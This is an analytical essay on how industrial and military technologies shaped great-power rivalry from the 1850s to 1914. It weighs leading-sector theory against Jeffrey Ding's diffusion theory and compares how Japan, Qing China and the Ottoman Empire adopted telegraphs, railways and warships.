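By the 1870s every great power had steam engines, railways and a telegraph network, and all of them could buy machines from British firms. They still gained very unequal amounts of industry over the next forty years. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's percentage share of the world's manufacturing output, counting handicrafts as well as factories:

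| Country | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
| United States | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 | 32.0 |
| Germany (German states in 1860) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| France | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Russia | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Austria-Hungary | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| China | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| India | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

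The figures for China and India are the least certain, because nobody at the time counted most handicraft work. The American rise also owes a lot to population, which roughly tripled. Bairoch also estimated manufacturing per head, setting Britain in 1900 at 100. Between 1860 and 1913 Britain rose from 64 to 115, the United States from 21 to 126, Germany from 15 to 85, and Russia from 8 to 20. In 1913 Germany made slightly more than Britain in total but about a quarter less per head.

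### Monopolies in new industries

The older explanation comes from Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson, political scientists who studied how leading states rise and decline. They gave most weight to the leading sector, a new, fast-growing industry whose profits supposedly make the country that dominates it the leading power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From laboratory to hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summarises the idea as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

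On this account, a country makes a breakthrough, and its firms are the only sellers for some years. They charge high prices abroad, and the profits pay for new factories and, through taxes, for a navy. Then foreign firms learn to make the same goods cheaply, prices fall, and the leader has to find another new industry or lose its place. Gilpin drew on the economist Raymond Vernon's 1966 "product cycle" theory, which described how production moves abroad once a product becomes standard.

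In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), Modelski and Thompson traced waves of innovation, each about half a century long, back to tenth-century China. They credited each leading state since 1500 with two waves, one before a great war and one after it. Britain's nineteenth-century leadership came from cotton and iron before the wars of 1792 to 1815, and from railways afterwards.

Cotton made Britain richer, but it is hard to find the lasting monopoly profits that the theory needs. By one estimate, cotton's share of the value added by British industry rose from under 3 percent in 1770 to more than 20 percent in 1831. Parliament tried to keep the technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. The technology spread anyway, and by 1799 William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building spinning machines in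 what is now Belgium. Competition among British spinners also drove down the price of a pound of fine yarn, from 38 shillings in 1786 to under 3 shillings in 1832. Much of the gain therefore went to people who bought cotton goods, many of them foreigners.

### Spreading a technology through the whole economy

*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) argues instead that a state pulls ahead by using a general-purpose technology more widely than its rivals do, even if somebody else invented it. Ding developed this explanation in a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

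| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When one country pulls ahead | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What it does better | Inventing, and keeping rivals out | Adopting the technology widely |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | Across many industries |
| Skills that matter most | Those of the best scientists and inventors | Those of large numbers of ordinary engineers |

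These contrasts follow from the nature of a general-purpose technology. It yields little until firms redesign their factories and retrain their workers, so the gains come late. A foreigner can copy an invention by reading a patent or hiring a mechanic, but adoption requires thousands of firms to solve their own practical problems. A few brilliant people may be enough to invent the technology, but every firm that adopts it needs competent engineers. Ding calls the schools, courses and associations that supply these engineers "skill infrastructure".

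Breadth matters because a small gain across many industries can add more to an economy than a large gain in one. If a new industry makes up 2 percent of an economy and doubles its output per worker, the whole economy grows by about 2 percent. A technology that raises output by only 10 percent, but in industries that make up 60 percent of the economy, adds 6 percent.

In an interview published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said that his book is meant to explain how technology gave Britain its lead in productivity, if technology was the main cause, rather than everything about why Britain became a great power. This limit matters for the balance of power because a country with a productive economy does not automatically have a large army. In 1914 the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactures but had only about 100,000 regular soldiers.

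### Britain before and after 1830

Ding's first case is Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution. His thesis treats the steam engine both as a candidate leading sector and as a candidate general-purpose technology, so the timing of its effects is a useful test. Crafts's growth accounts give steam the following contribution to British labour productivity:

| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year | Total added over the period |
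|---|---|---|
| 1760 to 1800 | 0.01 | 0.4 percent |
| 1800 to 1830 | 0.02 | 0.6 percent |
| 1830 to 1850 | 0.20 | 4 percent |
| 1850 to 1870 | 0.41 | 9 percent |
| 1870 to 1910 | 0.31 | 13 percent |

Crafts estimates that steam raised output per worker by about 1 percent over the seventy years to 1830. The early engines were few and burned a great deal of coal for the work they did. In 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam, used mostly for pumping and partly in factories, and about 120,000 horsepower of water wheels. Railways, steamships and efficient high-pressure engines came later. Growth accounting can miss benefits that spread from one industry to another, so the estimate may be somewhat low, but it would have to be low by a factor of ten or more for steam to have been important before 1830.

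The long delay before steam contributed much counts against the view that Britain's early monopoly of Watt's engine made it the leading power. Ding would expect such a delay, but it also creates a difficulty for him, because Britain had pulled ahead of France in income per head long before then. He therefore gives the main role to iron and to the machines that British workshops made from it. Cheap iron went into spinning frames, bridges, ploughs and machine tools, and its use spread over decades through many trades.

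Iron is a slightly awkward choice because people had used it for some three thousand years, and Lipsey and his co-authors list it as an ancient general-purpose technology, separate from the steam engine and the factory system. Cheap iron was new in Britain, as was mechanisation in general. If mechanisation is the technology, then "Britain rose because it mechanised most widely" comes close to describing the Industrial Revolution instead of explaining it.

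The skills half of Ding's argument gives a reason why Britain mechanised first. He points to the mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working men, and to associations that brought engineers, scientists and businessmen together. France had excellent engineering schools, but they mainly trained a small elite for the army and the state. However, Glasgow and London got their mechanics' institutes only in 1823, after mechanisation had begun. Apprenticeship is a more plausible explanation. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found that the English counties that industrialised were those that already had low wages and many mechanically skilled workers in the eighteenth century. This supports Ding's emphasis on ordinary skill, but not on the particular institutions he names.

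### America's machine tools and Germany's dyes

Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain because its factories adopted machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, more widely than factories anywhere else. Leading-sector theorists would expect Germany to have become the leading power, because it dominated new industries such as synthetic dyes. By 1913 German firms made more than four fifths of the world's supply, although an Englishman, William Perkin, had started the industry.

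American gunmakers developed milling machines to cut identical parts, so that a soldier could replace a broken piece without a smith to file it to fit. Makers of sewing machines, and later of bicycles and cars, adopted these tools and methods. By the 1900s American factories had roughly twice as much horsepower per worker as British ones. Congress had given land to the states in 1862 to fund colleges that taught engineering and farming, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, helped standardise parts and boilers.

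Electric power spread through American industry too late to explain the American lead. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) dates its takeoff to the 1920s, four decades after the light bulb and the first practical generators.

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per head in 1913 was about 8 percent higher in the United States than in Britain, and about a quarter lower in Germany. Ding studies productivity and so counts Germany as a state that did not catch up. But size mattered at least as much as efficiency to the balance of power before 1914. Germany had nearly 70 million people and made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and its neighbours were right to regard it as much stronger than it had been in 1870.

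Stephen Broadberry's estimates are a more serious challenge to Ding. He compared output per worker sector by sector and found that American factories were already about twice as productive as British ones around 1870, and that the ratio was much the same in 1913. The United States overtook Britain mostly by moving workers out of farming and improving its services, such as transport and finance. If machine tools gave American factories their edge, they did so mostly before the United States began to overtake Britain. Ding's point about breadth may still hold, since Broadberry links the gains in services to large organisations that used railways, telegraphs and new office methods, but machine tools probably had little to do with those gains.

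The American case also separates the two theories less clearly than it first appears to. The United States led the world in steel, with about two fifths of output in 1913, and steel is on most lists of leading sectors. The country also had huge deposits of coal, iron ore and copper and the largest internal market in the world.

### Japan and a statistical test

Ding's most useful case for telling the theories apart comes from the 1980s, when Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and sold about half the world's semiconductors. On the leading-sector view, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. Ding argues that this was because Japan's offices and shops were slow to use computers, even though its firms made excellent computer components. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan.

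In an *Asia Policy* review of Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen thought that the Japanese case strongly supported Ding, because leading-sector theory did not predict Japan's failure. David Kang disagreed, arguing that Japan never had a chance of matching the American economy, since it had about a third of America's population and would have needed three times its income per head. He also blamed complacency and the lack of economic reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019.

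Kang exaggerates the difference in population between the United States and Japan. He gives the United States 350 million people in the 1990s, but it had between 250 and 280 million, so Japan had nearly half as many. Ding replied that he measures power by combining economic size with efficiency, and that Japan was a real challenger. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per head reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent.

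Those two figures must use different measures, because a country with half the population and 85 percent of the income per head has only a little over 40 percent of the total output. The 71 percent probably reflects the very strong yen of the time, while the 85 percent allows for Japan's high prices. By the more cautious measure, which adjusts for prices, Japan was much further from overtaking the United States than Ding's reply implies, and a weaker form of Kang's objection stands. Slow adoption of computers can help to explain why Japan's income per head stopped catching up, but it isn't needed to explain why Japan's economy never became the largest.

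A defender of leading-sector theory could argue instead that the United States dominated a newer sector. By the 1990s most personal computers used Microsoft's software and Intel's processors, and both companies earned enormous profits.

Ding also tested his theory beyond the great powers by comparing a larger group of countries, and found that those with a broader base of software engineering skills took up computers faster. This supports the link between skills and adoption for one recent technology, though countries that train many software engineers may do so because their firms already use computers. The comparison does not test the other half of the theory, that wide adoption makes a state rise.

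In *Research*, a web page that summarises his work, Ding also describes an article that adds the Soviet Union after 1945 as a case of strong invention and weak adoption. The steel industry is a good example. Soviet engineers were among the pioneers of casting steel in a continuous strand instead of separate blocks, but in the late 1980s Soviet mills still cast less than a fifth of their steel that way, while Japanese mills cast more than nine tenths.

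### Can anyone apply the theory in advance?

In the *Asia Policy* discussion, Drezner accepted that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors. His main complaint was that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Governments can't spread a general-purpose technology faster than their rivals until they know which technology it is. This problem is worse because, on Ding's account, a power transition begins decades before anyone can see it, and few politicians plan that far ahead.

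Wei and Solingen made a similar objection about institutions. They wanted Ding, who argues that good skill infrastructure spreads technology, to identify which features make it good without relying on the results. Otherwise a historian can find colleges and associations in any country that succeeded and credit them for its success. They also noted that much of the basic argument had appeared in 1958, when Albert Hirschman recommended investing in industries with many links to the rest of an economy.

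Ding replied that these institutions have changed form with each technology, from evening lectures for mechanics to university degrees in computer science, but all were meant to widen the supply of engineers. That is fair, though a government in 1850 could not have used it to decide what to build. He suggested identifying general-purpose technologies with Sergio Petralia's method, which counts how many kinds of patent use words related to a given technology. Patents have been a poor guide here, since Moser and Nicholas's citation counts made electricity look less general than chemistry. A minister relying on those counts in 1900 might have concluded that Germany, with its chemists, had picked the right technology.

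Drezner also found the theory "devoid of politics", since new technologies create losers who try to stop them. Ding accepted that this needs more work. He suggested that when a government protects one industry, a small group gains a lot and lobbies hard for the policy, whereas the benefits of training engineers are spread over the whole country, so hardly anyone lobbies for it. He thinks a decentralised system of schools and colleges may cope better with this problem. American history gives him some support, since the states ran the land-grant colleges, but nineteenth-century Germany also had many competing states, and its universities produced the chemists.

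The historian of technology Victor Seow asked how anyone knows that a technology has spread. A country may have railways on the map but few trains that run on time, and officials have reasons to overstate what they have built. In 1914 Russia had one of the longest railway networks in the world, but total mileage was a poor measure of its military usefulness, because the lines in the western provinces were so sparse that Russia's army took much longer to assemble than Germany's.

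### Electricity and the armies of 1914

Ding and Dafoe apply similar reasoning to armed forces. They expect a general-purpose technology to change military strength through many separate uses, after a long delay, and partly by making the factories that supply the army more productive. They expect armies that can draw on strong civilian industry to gain the most. They consider this more likely than Drezner's view that civilian technologies spread quickly and so help weaker states to catch up.

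Electricity is the main case. In 1896 a writer predicted electric rays that would revolutionise war, and in 1911 an American magazine imagined invisible currents that would blow up an enemy's ammunition stores by 1950. In practice, electricity was useful to armies and navies but did not give them a war-winning weapon. They used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns, and dreadnoughts depended on electrical instruments to collect ranges and pass them to the gun turrets.

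The delays in military adoption were long, and some had nothing to do with engineering. The United States Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it part of its operations, because captains feared losing their authority at sea to orders from shore. Armies also had trouble keeping electricians. Before the First World War, an American electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The U.S. Army had wired its coastal forts for direct current but switched to alternating current when differing from the civilian power companies became too expensive.

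Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test the importance of civilian industry. The Russian army made a serious effort to electrify. It trained scientists, paid for research and subsidised manufacturers, and it had expertise in electric mines. But Russia imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not replace them when the First World War cut off supplies. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, Russia did not match Britain's 1910 electricity output per head until 1930. At Tannenberg, in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. Its radio operators sent marching orders that the Germans could read, and the Germans captured about 100,000 men.

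Russia's defeat at Tannenberg is weaker evidence for the importance of industry than it seems. Germany had one of the best electrical industries in the world, yet a few weeks later its cavalry commanders in France also sent uncoded radio messages, which helped the French before the Battle of the Marne. Poor training and haste explain both armies' uncoded messages better than a shortage of factories does. Russia also lost because its generals had let their armies drift too far apart to help each other, and the Germans used railways to move troops from one to the other.

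Ding and Dafoe use submarines as a control. Submarines had few civilian uses, so Russia's weak industrial base should have held it back less there than in electricity, and they find that Russia did keep closer to Britain in submarines. Russia launched the first submarine designed to lay mines underwater, and in 1916 and 1917 its newest class in the Baltic sank eight merchant ships, while British submarines there sank 15 in all. But the British had only about nine boats in the Baltic. Dependence on foreign industry evidently affected Russia's submarines too. Most of the new Russian boats went to sea with weak engines, some of them taken from river gunboats, because the diesels that Russia had ordered from Germany never arrived.

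The broader claim that industry helps armies has better support. Ding and Dafoe cite Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that economically developed countries fought more effectively, even after allowing for the size of their economies. The delay and the variety of uses in the electricity case are also convincing. The comparison with Russia adds less, because it compares a backward great power with an advanced one.

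### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation, once somebody has shown that it works, depends on two requirements. The first is money, especially the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the parts. The second is organisational capital, his term for an armed force's ability to change how it recruits, trains and promotes people. Forces tend to have more of it if they spend money on experiments and define their main task broadly, and less if they are old and have many established groups.

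These requirements affect how long a lead lasts. Rich rivals quickly copy an innovation that is expensive but fits existing habits, but they may fail to copy one that requires a new kind of organisation, so its early adopters keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz's best example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy built the first ones, but the United States and Japan learned to use them in groups much more effectively, while most other navies never tried.

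The theory fits nineteenth-century wars well. Breech-loading rifles suited armies that already had riflemen, and every great power had them within a few years of 1866. The Prussian General Staff cost little, but it was harder to copy than a rifle because it required aristocratic commanders to accept plans from professional officers. France's misuse of the mitrailleuse in 1870 also came from poor organisation, not a lack of money.

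Horowitz looks at one innovation at a time, while Ding and Dafoe look at what affects all the innovations that come from one technology. A navy's attitude to radio may differ from its attitude to searchlights, but it needs electricians for both. The two theories therefore identify different obstacles, and either one can hold a state back. Russia lacked electricians in 1914. The American navy had access to them in 1899, but its captains did not want radio.

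### The four inventions

The marine chronometer, the steamship, quinine and the telegraph are a reasonable test of how widely Ding's theory applies, because he did not build it on those cases.

The steamship fits Ding's theory best. Steamers ran commercially on rivers from 1807 but took over most ocean cargo only from the 1870s, after decades of improvement to engines and boilers. Britain's lead came to depend on its many engineers, shipyards and ironworks, as the theory predicts, and French designs for particular warships did not overcome that lead. But the case also fits leading-sector theory, since British yards launched nearly three fifths of the world's new merchant tonnage in 1913. Other countries gained from steamships without building or running many of them, as Japan did from trade through the Suez Canal.

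The chronometer fits Ding's theory badly, because it partly replaced the mathematical skill needed to find longitude by lunar distances. Britain took an early lead in using it mostly because East India Company captains could afford it. Horowitz's two requirements better explain the Royal Navy's delay, since naval officers lacked the money and the Admiralty took decades to organise a supply of its own.

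Using quinine took almost no industry or engineers. The French army could buy as much as it liked, so its neglect of the drug was a failure of organisation. The Dutch came close to the kind of monopoly on supply that leading-sector theorists associate with national power, yet the Netherlands remained a small power. Those theorists could reasonably reply that the cinchona bark industry was far too small to make a state powerful.

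The telegraph fits Ding's theory least well of the four. Its benefits came quickly, reaching the cotton trade within weeks of the 1866 cable. Every great power adopted the telegraph widely at home, so breadth of adoption does not explain who gained power from it. Britain gained because its firms owned most of the submarine cables. This is much closer to the near-monopoly described in leading-sector theory, though the advantage came less from profits than from control over other countries' messages. Ding's measure, productivity across the whole economy, would miss most of this advantage, because reading Germany's telegrams did not raise British output per worker.

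## Could states outside Europe use the same technologies to resist?

European and American firms would sell steamships, telegraph wire and field guns to almost any government that could pay. Menelik's imported rifles helped him to beat Italy at Adwa, although Ethiopia had hardly any industry. Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire bought on a much larger scale, and for decades. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia, while China had lost wars to France and Japan, and the Ottoman government had signed over part of its taxes to foreign creditors. Their equipment differed much less than their fortunes:

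| | Japan | China | Ottoman Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state telegraph line | 1870, Tokyo to Yokohama | 1877 in Taiwan; 1881, Tianjin to Shanghai | 1855 |
| First lasting railway | 1872 | 1881 | 1856, in Egypt |
| Owner of the land telegraph | The state | Chinese merchants under official supervision | The state |
| Owner of the main undersea cables | A Danish company | Danish and British companies | Mostly a British company |
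| Owner of the railways in the 1890s | The state and Japanese companies | The state and a Chinese company | Mostly British, French and German companies |
| Source of the largest warships | Britain and France | Germany | Britain and France |
| Who repaired them | Japanese dockyards | Chinese dockyards with foreign engineers | The Istanbul dockyard with British engineers |

### Japan's purchases and taxes

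In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, to demand that Japan open its ports. Two were steamers, which towed in the two sailing ships. When he returned in 1854, his presents included a working telegraph and a quarter-size steam locomotive with its own track. The treaties that followed let foreigners trade in Japanese ports and, from 1866, held most import duties to about 5 percent.

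Japan's regional lords and its military ruler, the shogun, began to buy ships. The Dutch king gave Japan its first steam warship in 1855, and Dutch officers taught Japanese crews at Nagasaki. By 1868 the Japanese had acquired well over a hundred Western vessels, many of them old. That year an alliance of lords overthrew the shogun in the name of the emperor, whose reign, the Meiji period, lasted until 1912.

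The new government hired foreigners to build things and then to teach. British engineers put up the telegraph between Tokyo and Yokohama and later built an 18-mile railway between the two cities. The Imperial College of Engineering opened in Tokyo in 1873 under Henry Dyer, a Scottish engineer in his mid-twenties. Its students spent two years on general science, two on a speciality and two on practical work. This training is close to what Ding means by widening the supply of ordinary engineers. In the mid-1870s the government employed about 500 foreigners at high salaries, and a decade later fewer than 200 remained. By 1896 Japan had about 2,300 miles of railway.

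The Japanese government could pay for this because it reformed its taxes first. It abolished the lords' domains in 1871, and in 1873 it replaced payments in rice with a money tax of 3 percent of the value of farmland. This tax supplied most of its revenue in the 1870s. In 1876 it converted the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class, into bonds. It borrowed abroad only twice before 1897, taking £1 million in 1870 and £2.4 million in 1873.

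For a long time these reforms did little for industry. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, found that 80 percent of Japan's exports were still primary products, such as raw materials, in 1883. Over the next thirteen years the share of manufactured goods tripled, to about 60 percent. They think the cause was the growing number of technical books in Japanese. In 1870, 84 percent of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese had no words for many of the machines and processes. The government therefore paid for technical dictionaries and translations, and by 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

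To test this, the economists scored each industry by how closely the vocabulary of its manuals matched that of British patents. Cotton spinning scored high and charcoal-making scored low. In Japan, exports from an industry one standard deviation above the average score grew 12 percentage points a year faster than those of the average industry. The pattern appeared only after the translations, and it did not appear in poorer countries without such books. Another change in the 1880s that favoured the same industries, such as the opening of the first large steam-powered cotton mill at Osaka in 1883, could also explain the result. A general improvement, such as the new central bank of 1882, is a less likely explanation because it should have helped charcoal-makers too.

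### The Qing arsenals

British steamers, among them the *Nemesis*, had exposed China's weakness in the First Opium War, and in 1860 British and French troops occupied Beijing. Officials of China's ruling Qing dynasty then began a programme they called "self-strengthening". They first tried to buy a navy, and in 1862 the government ordered a flotilla of steamers from Britain through Horatio Lay, who ran China's customs service. The British captain refused to take orders from Chinese provincial officials, and China sent the ships away.

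China then began to make its own ships and guns. Elman (2004), in *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms*, describes the two main sites. In 1865 Li Hongzhang, a provincial governor who became the leading figure in the programme, took over an American machine shop in Shanghai, which grew into the Jiangnan Arsenal. A French-run navy yard opened at Fuzhou in 1866 and employed 3,000 people at its peak. By 1874 it had spent 5.4 million taels (a tael of silver was worth about a third of a pound), roughly twice what Japan spent on its own French-run yard at Yokosuka over a shorter period. Elman reports that Jiangnan launched a warship of 1,800 horsepower with 26 guns in 1872, while the largest wooden warships at Yokosuka, finished in 1887 and 1888, had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns.

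China was also translating Western works before Japan was. By mid-1879 the Jiangnan Arsenal had published 98 of them and sold 31,111 copies, including 904 of a book on Krupp guns. A Japanese diplomat bought a dozen titles on science and technology in 1872, and the Japanese adopted the Chinese word for chemistry. Elman thinks some of these translations arguably had more influence in Japan than in China. The arsenal's students still practised the formal essays that the civil service examinations required, because an official career carried far more prestige than engineering.

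But the yards built old designs. The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* notes that Fuzhou's first contract was for ships of 150 horsepower when the best in Europe had 750. China did not begin building compound engines until 1877. Jiangnan's rifles cost more than imported Remingtons and shot worse. At Fuzhou, a small group of Europeans together earned 12,000 taels a month, while 2,000 Chinese workmen together earned 10,000.

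The China Merchants' Steam Navigation Company, which Li sponsored in 1872 to compete with foreign shipping lines, did better at first. Merchants ran it under official supervision, with 2.15 million taels in interest-free government loans, and by 1876 it was the largest shipping firm in China. Its fleet totaled about 30,000 tons in 1877, after it bought out an American rival, but was no larger in the early 1890s. By then Japan's steam merchant fleet had passed 100,000 tons.

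The telegraph came late to China because officials feared that it would help foreigners more than the state. A Danish company landed a cable near Shanghai in 1871 without waiting for permission. Li Hongzhang used Danish engineers to build the first long Chinese line, about 950 miles from Tianjin to Shanghai, which opened only in 1881. Railways came later still. In 1877 officials bought a short British-built line near Shanghai and tore it up, and in 1896 China had only about 370 miles of track.

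### Why did China lose?

France had not declared war, so the Chinese let a French squadron sail upriver and anchor beside the Fuzhou fleet. On 23 August 1884 the squadron opened fire and destroyed nearly all of the eleven Chinese ships in about fifteen minutes. The Chinese ships were all wooden and at least nine years old. China had more than fifty modern naval vessels, but they belonged to four separate fleets. Li Hongzhang had sent two ships from his northern fleet and then called them back, saying that he needed them against Japan.

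He then built up the northern fleet with purchases. Its two German-built ironclads, which reached China in 1885, were stronger than anything Japan had. When war with Japan began in July 1894, foreign newspapers generally expected China to win. Elman gives these numbers:

| | Japan | China, all four fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Warships | 32 | about 65 |
| Torpedo boats | 23 | 43 |

China's northern fleet, which did nearly all the fighting, was about equal to the whole Japanese navy. On 17 September 1894 it lost five ships near the mouth of the Yalu River, and the Japanese lost none. In February 1895 the survivors surrendered at their base. China gave up Taiwan and agreed to pay 200 million taels.

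Historians have offered many explanations for China's naval defeats in 1884 and 1894. Divided command is a good explanation for 1884, when a combined Chinese navy would have badly outnumbered the French squadron. It is a weaker one for 1894, because the two fleets that met were fairly evenly matched.

The treaties are a poor explanation for why China had less success than Japan. Foreign powers held import duties to about 5 percent in both countries, and China's foreign-managed customs service collected much of the money that paid for its arsenals.

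A shortage of money explains more, but the shortage came from how the government collected and spent it. Fuzhou had plenty at the start, but its budget made no allowance for inflation or new machinery, and the customs office that was meant to supply 600,000 taels a year was sending less than 200,000 by 1895. Sng and Moriguchi, in *Asia's Little Divergence*, trace the weakness to China's size. They argue that before 1850 an emperor could not watch distant officials closely enough to stop them from overcharging taxpayers, so he kept taxes low and the government small. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, extend the argument to the arrival of the Western powers, which they say gave a small state strong reason to centralise but put conflicting demands on a large one. The mid-1870s fit this account well. While the dockyards were cutting back, China's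 arsenals were mostly making ammunition for an army that was reconquering Xinjiang, more than 1,500 miles from the coast.

Court politics also mattered. The most famous complaint is about the Empress Dowager Cixi's spending on her Summer Palace. Elman accepts that money was tight but not that the palace emptied the treasury. The examination system probably did more harm than the palace because it drew ambitious students away from engineering.

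Training best explains the outcome of the fighting. Elman cites Allen Fung, who found that Chinese troops were well armed early in the war, but that Japanese troops were better trained and outnumbered them in the main battles. At sea, Japanese crews handled their ships more skilfully and had newer ships with faster-firing guns. Elman warns against assuming from the defeat that self-strengthening had been bound to fail. People in both countries came to that conclusion after 1895, although Chinese warships had impressed Japanese visitors a few years earlier.

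### Japan's war with Russia

After defeating China, Japan spent most of the indemnity from China on its own army and navy. The indemnity and an extra payment for returning a piece of Manchuria came to more than three years of the government's prewar revenue. Japan also used the money to go onto the gold standard in 1897, which made foreign lenders trust it more. This money therefore helped to pay for Japan's victory over Russia.

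Japan relied heavily on European shipyards and foreign loans to win that war. When it destroyed the Russian fleet at Tsushima in 1905, all its battleships and armoured cruisers had been built in Europe. Foreign loans of £82 million covered about two fifths of the cost of the war. Japan sold them mostly in London and New York and secured them on its customs and tobacco revenue. Bonds sold at home paid for much of the rest. Still, Japan could do much that it could not have done in the 1850s. Its own dockyards refitted the fleet between battles, its own engineers had developed the wireless sets that reported the Russians' approach, and its taxpayers could service the debt. The war made Japan a great power. It had ruled Taiwan as a colony since 1895, and in 1910 it annexed Korea as well.

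### The Ottoman telegraph and the Ottoman debt

The Ottoman Empire was the first of the three to adopt the telegraph. Britain and France ran wires to the Black Sea during the Crimean War, in which they fought beside the Ottomans against Russia. The Ottoman Telegraph Administration began work on 15 September 1855, according to *Telegraph in the Ottoman State* (Çabuk and Yanmaz, 2024). By about 1870 the network had roughly 15,000 miles of line. One branch reached the Persian Gulf and carried messages between Britain and India.

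Telegraph lines were quick to build because they needed only poles and wire, whereas a railway needed level ground, bridges and a great deal of capital. *Ottoman Telegraph Officials Between Guilt and Innocence* describes how the Ottoman sultan and his officials used the telegraph to assert central authority in distant provinces and to check on local governors. Foreigners ran the first offices, mostly in French, but the state soon adapted Morse code to Turkish, trained its own operators and opened a workshop in Istanbul for telegraph instruments.

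A British firm, the Eastern Telegraph Company, laid most of the undersea cables. *The Eastern Telegraph Company in the Ottoman Empire* (2023) argues from company and Ottoman records that the company had less control than it appeared to, since Ottoman officials influenced how it worked. The telegraph is therefore a poor example of dependence on foreigners. The telegraph's weakness as a tool of government was that anyone who held the offices could use it. In July 1908 rebellious army officers in Macedonia sent telegrams demanding a constitution, and the sultan gave way within days. John Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, notes that Turkish schoolchildren still read about the operators who helped Mustafa Kemal organise resistance to the Allied occupation after 1918.

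The Ottoman Empire's finances were in much worse shape. It took its first foreign loan in 1854, to pay for the Crimean War, and kept borrowing for new wars, palaces and old debts. In the 1860s and 1870s it also bought one of the world's larger ironclad fleets. In October 1875, when interest was taking about half its revenue, it stopped paying its creditors the full amount due. From 1881 a council of European bondholders collected the taxes on salt, spirits, stamps and several other items through its own staff, which grew to thousands.

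Foreign companies built most of the Ottoman railways, usually with a government guarantee of income per kilometre. The navy, which relied on British engineers, mostly rusted at anchor after 1878. To rebuild it, the government ordered two modern battleships from British yards and paid for them partly with public donations. Both were almost ready in August 1914 when Britain seized them for its own fleet, although the empire was still neutral. Japan, by contrast, was building its own battleships by then.

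### Measuring arrival and use

The Ottoman telegraph came into use 15 years before Japan's and 26 years before China's first long line, but dates of first use are poor evidence of how far a technology had spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average delay of 45 years between invention and adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The estimate in their working paper (Comin and Hobijn 2008) was 47 years.

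They did not look up when each country bought its first machine. They inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. Leaving out the effects of income, their equation is:

log(use) = a + b × t + k × log(t − T)

Here t is the year and T is the year of adoption. The last term adds about k/10 to growth ten years after adoption but only k/50 after fifty years. A country whose growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have adopted recently. The constant a captures how heavily the country uses the technology, whenever it started. Adding their figures for Japan to the year of each invention gives the following dates:

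| Technology | Invention | Average lag | Estimated adoption in Japan | First use in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 years | about 1874 | 1870 |
| Passenger railway | 1825 | 101 years | about 1890 | 1872 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 1901 | 1855 |

The gap for ships is 46 years. Some of it is real, since a few second-hand steamers are very different from a merchant fleet, but the model also fits Japan's shipping badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its ships. The railway estimates are worse. The same method gives a date of about 1931 for Britain's adoption of passenger trains, a century after it opened the first intercity line. Comin and Hobijn admit that the model fits telegraphs and passenger railways poorly because it assumes that every country followed the American trend. Their averages are useful for comparing groups of countries,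 but not for dating one country's railways. The published tables give no separate results for China or the Ottoman Empire.

One contractor can build a first telegraph line in a few months, but widespread use needs thousands of operators, repair crews and customers, and a steady budget. Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies spread especially slowly for this reason. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries poor countries have been catching up in how soon a technology arrives, but falling further behind in how much they use it. In their model, these two changes account for about 80 percent of the growth in the income gap since 1820.

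### What three cases can support

The technologies were generally easy to buy. Suppliers sold to all three states, although they could impose conditions or keep the goods, as with China's flotilla and the two Ottoman battleships. Skilled crews, regular taxes and a single command accounted for much of the difference between Japan and China. Japan won in 1894 with mostly imported heavy ships, when its factories had only begun to export, so heavy industry mattered less than one might expect.

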